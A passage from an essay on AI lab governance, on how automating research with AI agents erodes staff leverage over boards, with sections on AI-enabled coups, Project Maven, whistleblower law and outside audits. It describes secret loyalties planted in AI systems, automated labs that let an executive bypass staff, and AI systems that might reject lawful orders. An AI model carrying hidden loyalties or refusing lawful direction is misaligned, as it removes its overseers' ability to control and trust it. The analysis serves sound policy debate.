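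An AI regulator could copy all three measures, although repeating a measurement is easier with smoke than with AI. It would also need a legal right to the evidence. Liam Byrne, a member of the British parliament, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had legitimate secrets to protect, but an auditor who depends on the company's permission cannot make it redact only those. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs. They would see more there, but they would also work every day alongside the people they were supposed to judge.

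Public computers would let governments run their own experiments. The British institute has priority access to £1.5 billion worth of them, which is enough to study models that anyone can download and to train smaller ones. But that sum is about 0.3% of what the four largest cloud companies reportedly planned to spend in 2026, and officials can't examine a model that its owner won't hand over, however much computing they have.

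Governments sometimes fill the gap by accepting help from the companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab's main job is to detect biological threats, so accepting the credits may be a good bargain. But such a gift would create a serious conflict of interest for a body that had to decide whether those models were safe to release.

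A government could build the most expertise by asking a national laboratory to learn to train advanced models itself. The American laboratories already have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with clearances. Only this proposal would give the government replacements if a company's researchers walked out. It would take years, though, and the laboratory would have to recruit from the same few hundred people as everyone else. Another team advancing the technology might also add to the danger it was meant to control. If the laboratory succeeded, its directors would have a budget to defend and knowledge that few officials could check, much as the directors of the weapons laboratories did when Carter wanted to stop nuclear testing.

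## Will AI that does research end the dependence, and what would be lost?

AI will probably end companies' dependence on most of their researchers before it ends their dependence on the few who direct the work. If it eventually replaces those few as well, researchers could no longer defeat a board by walking out, but they would also lose that means of restraining a reckless chief executive.

### How automation changes the bargain

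The damage from a walkout is roughly the monthly loss times the number of months it takes to replace the people who left. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, shorten the replacement time. Fewer tasks need a particular person, and a newcomer can ask an agent how a system works instead of waiting for a colleague to explain it. Agents can also leave fuller records, because their session logs include failed attempts, which researchers rarely write down. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. The mechanics in Crozier's tobacco factories would have lost their power if the production workers had found such a substitute.

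Agents also raise the monthly loss, because each person who directs them is responsible for more work. In the earlier example, losing a group of experts cost a company $50 million a month for 12 months, or $600 million. Suppose agents double what the group produces, so that its absence costs $100 million a month. If replacing the group then takes four months, the total is $400 million and the threat is weaker. If it takes eight months, the total is $800 million, and the experts have more leverage even though they are easier to replace.

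The Shapley value gives a similarly mixed result. If a $90 million project needs an owner and nine experts, all of them essential, each of the ten gets $9 million. If AI agents take over the jobs of seven experts, the owner and the two remaining experts get $30 million each. The experts' combined share falls from $81 million to $60 million, but each of the two who remain gets more than three times as much as before. Two people can also agree to leave more easily than nine, because they don't need to write a letter and collect signatures.

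### What the labs' figures show so far

Agents are taking over longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours by this measure, close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

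Progress on the labs' own work is slower. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's results predict that agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as they manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as they manage inside Google. A board judging whether its company could survive a walkout should use the internal figures.

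OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that many researchers value the agents more than a large part of their team, but it does not show which colleagues they would keep.

Even the people who lead training runs, the scarcest group in 2026, may not stay scarce. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents did well at monitoring training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that the researchers' edge in ideas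 would last.

People are still better at judging what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But this advantage may also be shrinking, though the evidence is about choosing the next step in a research session, which is a smaller decision than choosing what to study. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice in sessions at Anthropic beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

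Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI probably explained most of the increase. But human code review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the work still had to wait for people who could judge the code.

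Google's evidence is harder to interpret. The company's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. AI wrote more than 75% of its lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Yet the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have meant any help from AI, however modest, or research may have sped up since the report. He also has a commercial reason to advertise his lab's progress.

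The 88% covers every change that needed a person, no matter who, so it doesn't measure staff leverage. A lab can lose any one engineer if hundreds can give the guidance, but three people have a veto if only they can guide the most important 1% of changes.

Some researchers use agents far more than others. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, while Udinmwen reports that top researchers use $23,000 worth. The heaviest users will be very hard to replace if directing many agents is a rare talent, but less so if it is mostly a habit their colleagues can learn. According to gentic.news, Anthropic expects that people will probably keep setting the direction while firms of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. Ten resignations at such a firm could remove the work of a thousand people.

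OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set its priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. If agents could do the rest of the work, a board in the position of OpenAI's in 2023 could dismiss the chief executive and give the agents new instructions. But that would work only if the people who administer the computers obeyed the board. If they obeyed the chief executive instead, the board might lose even its power to stop the work.

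### Why needing people can protect the public

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that dependence on other people has always limited those who want to seize power. Leaders have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that can do the same jobs would remove that need.

The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or the army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Today, an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would need engineers to do the work and colleagues who failed to notice, but in an automated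 lab he could give the job to the AI.

There are good historical reasons to take this seriously. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers called a general strike, senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp had soldiers but could not govern without people who knew how to run a state, and he gave up after four days.

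Suppose a plan needs the help of 50 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, that chance rises to 59%. Real people influence one another, and a refusal matters only if nobody else will do the job, so the true difference could be smaller. Even so, relying on 50 people would be as safe for a plotter as relying on five only if the staff were unusually loyal.

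Davidson and his coauthors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most capable ones. Such refusals could restore some of the check lost when AI replaces human experts. But whoever trains the systems decides what they refuse, and a system that also rejected lawful orders would create a new kind of expert veto.

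### Google and the drone videos

Research staff have sometimes stopped a company from doing legal work they considered wrong. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and objects in drone video, and Google took a contract to help. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in "the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

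The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, so Google gave up little, although some managers had hoped for much larger military deals. Losing even a few leading AI researchers could have cost more. The staff did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors. By 2025, the spending limit on the main Maven contract held by the data company Palantir had passed $1 billion.

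Google then moved back toward military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons from its AI principles, less than seven years after adopting it alongside the decision its staff had won in 2018. That December the Pentagon launched an AI service for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. Other leading AI companies had also started accepting military work, which probably weakened the objectors because they had fewer places to go.

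### Who elected the researchers?

Google's unelected engineers refused to help with an elected government's project. Someone who believes that better software would help the armed forces avoid killing civilians could reasonably resent their interference. AI researchers are also a small and very well-paid group. They serve no fixed term, and the public cannot remove them or appeal against their decisions.

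Many AI lab staff own shares that would lose value if their company slowed down. If a board halted a training run because early tests looked dangerous, staff could threaten to join a rival that would carry on. They would be using the same power that Google staff used to oppose Project Maven, but to remove a protection. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated a board whose stated duty was to humanity, when many of them were about to sell shares.

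Needing many people to carry out a plan protects the public only if those people refuse harmful orders far more often than sensible ones. If each of 50 people had a 1% chance of refusing a sensible order, there would be about a 60% chance that nobody refused. If each had a 10% chance of refusing a harmful order, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.5%. Money can reverse this pattern by making most people want to refuse a cautious order instead.

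This objection is stronger in disputes about company policy than in a coup. Researchers who would gain from a faster product launch have much less to gain from helping their chief executive take over a government, and most would probably be horrified by the idea. It would be reasonable to value staff as a defense against extreme abuses without giving them the final decision on when to release a model.

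### Telling a refusal from a veto

A legitimate refusal is easier to recognize when people give their reasons publicly, so that others can judge them. It is also more convincing when they lose something by refusing, since people who lose nothing, or profit, may have other motives. Legitimacy is also clearer when workers only decline to do something themselves, because the overseer can still find someone else. Workers who demand a particular policy or a new board are trying to take over the overseer's job. This distinction is less clear when nobody else can do the work, because a refusal then decides whether it gets done.

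The OpenAI letter of 2023 does badly on these tests. Its signers gave public reasons, but most would have lost little by leaving because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they demanded a new board. Whatever one thinks of the board, their mass threat to leave was a veto over its decision.

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944, does much better. He gave up his place in the most important physics project in the world, while suspected of spying, and asked for nothing in return. He falls short only in not giving his reasons publicly when he left. The authorities let him go on condition that he did not discuss those reasons with his colleagues, and he did not tell the full story until 1985. Anyone who works on secret projects may face the same restriction, so silence should not count heavily against them.

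Joseph Rotblat's departure did not stop the Manhattan Project, while the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave for Microsoft got their CEO reinstated. Microsoft's job offer made their threat credible, but it also made their motives harder to trust. Overseers will therefore tend to give in to the people whose refusals are least clearly based on principle.

### Whistleblowers, signatures and audits

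If staff lose the power to withhold their work, the law could still protect them when they reveal what a company is doing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars the developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report that the company has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe is, roughly, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

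The act covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who only trains models may have no protection. It also protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, which excludes reports to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 over how he had communicated with METR, would therefore probably get little help from the act even if his account is right.

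A separate California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but not those who refuse lawful work because they think it is dangerous. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so the act should cover an employee there who reports that the company has misled investors about safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by early 2026. The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

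These protections help only if someone sees what is happening, and in an automated lab an executive might give agents a dangerous task without any employee knowing. A company could require several people to sign before anyone changes a model's basic instructions or starts a large training run, much as the president needs signed assessments from the weapons laboratory directors. A plotter would then still need several people's consent, even when nobody needs their labor. This would work only if the chief executive could not dismiss a signer who refused, so the board would have to appoint the signers. They would also need enough time to understand what they were approving, which would be hard in a company where human review is already the bottleneck.

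Outside auditors don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs, but they may depend on the company for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions relied on the missing parts. Readers know that the public evidence is incomplete but cannot check the rest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress demand the full report.

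Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This could replace some of the visibility its staff have today, but Anthropic is offering the access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A law could give evaluators a right to the evidence and let them report to a regulator whatever the company keeps from the public.
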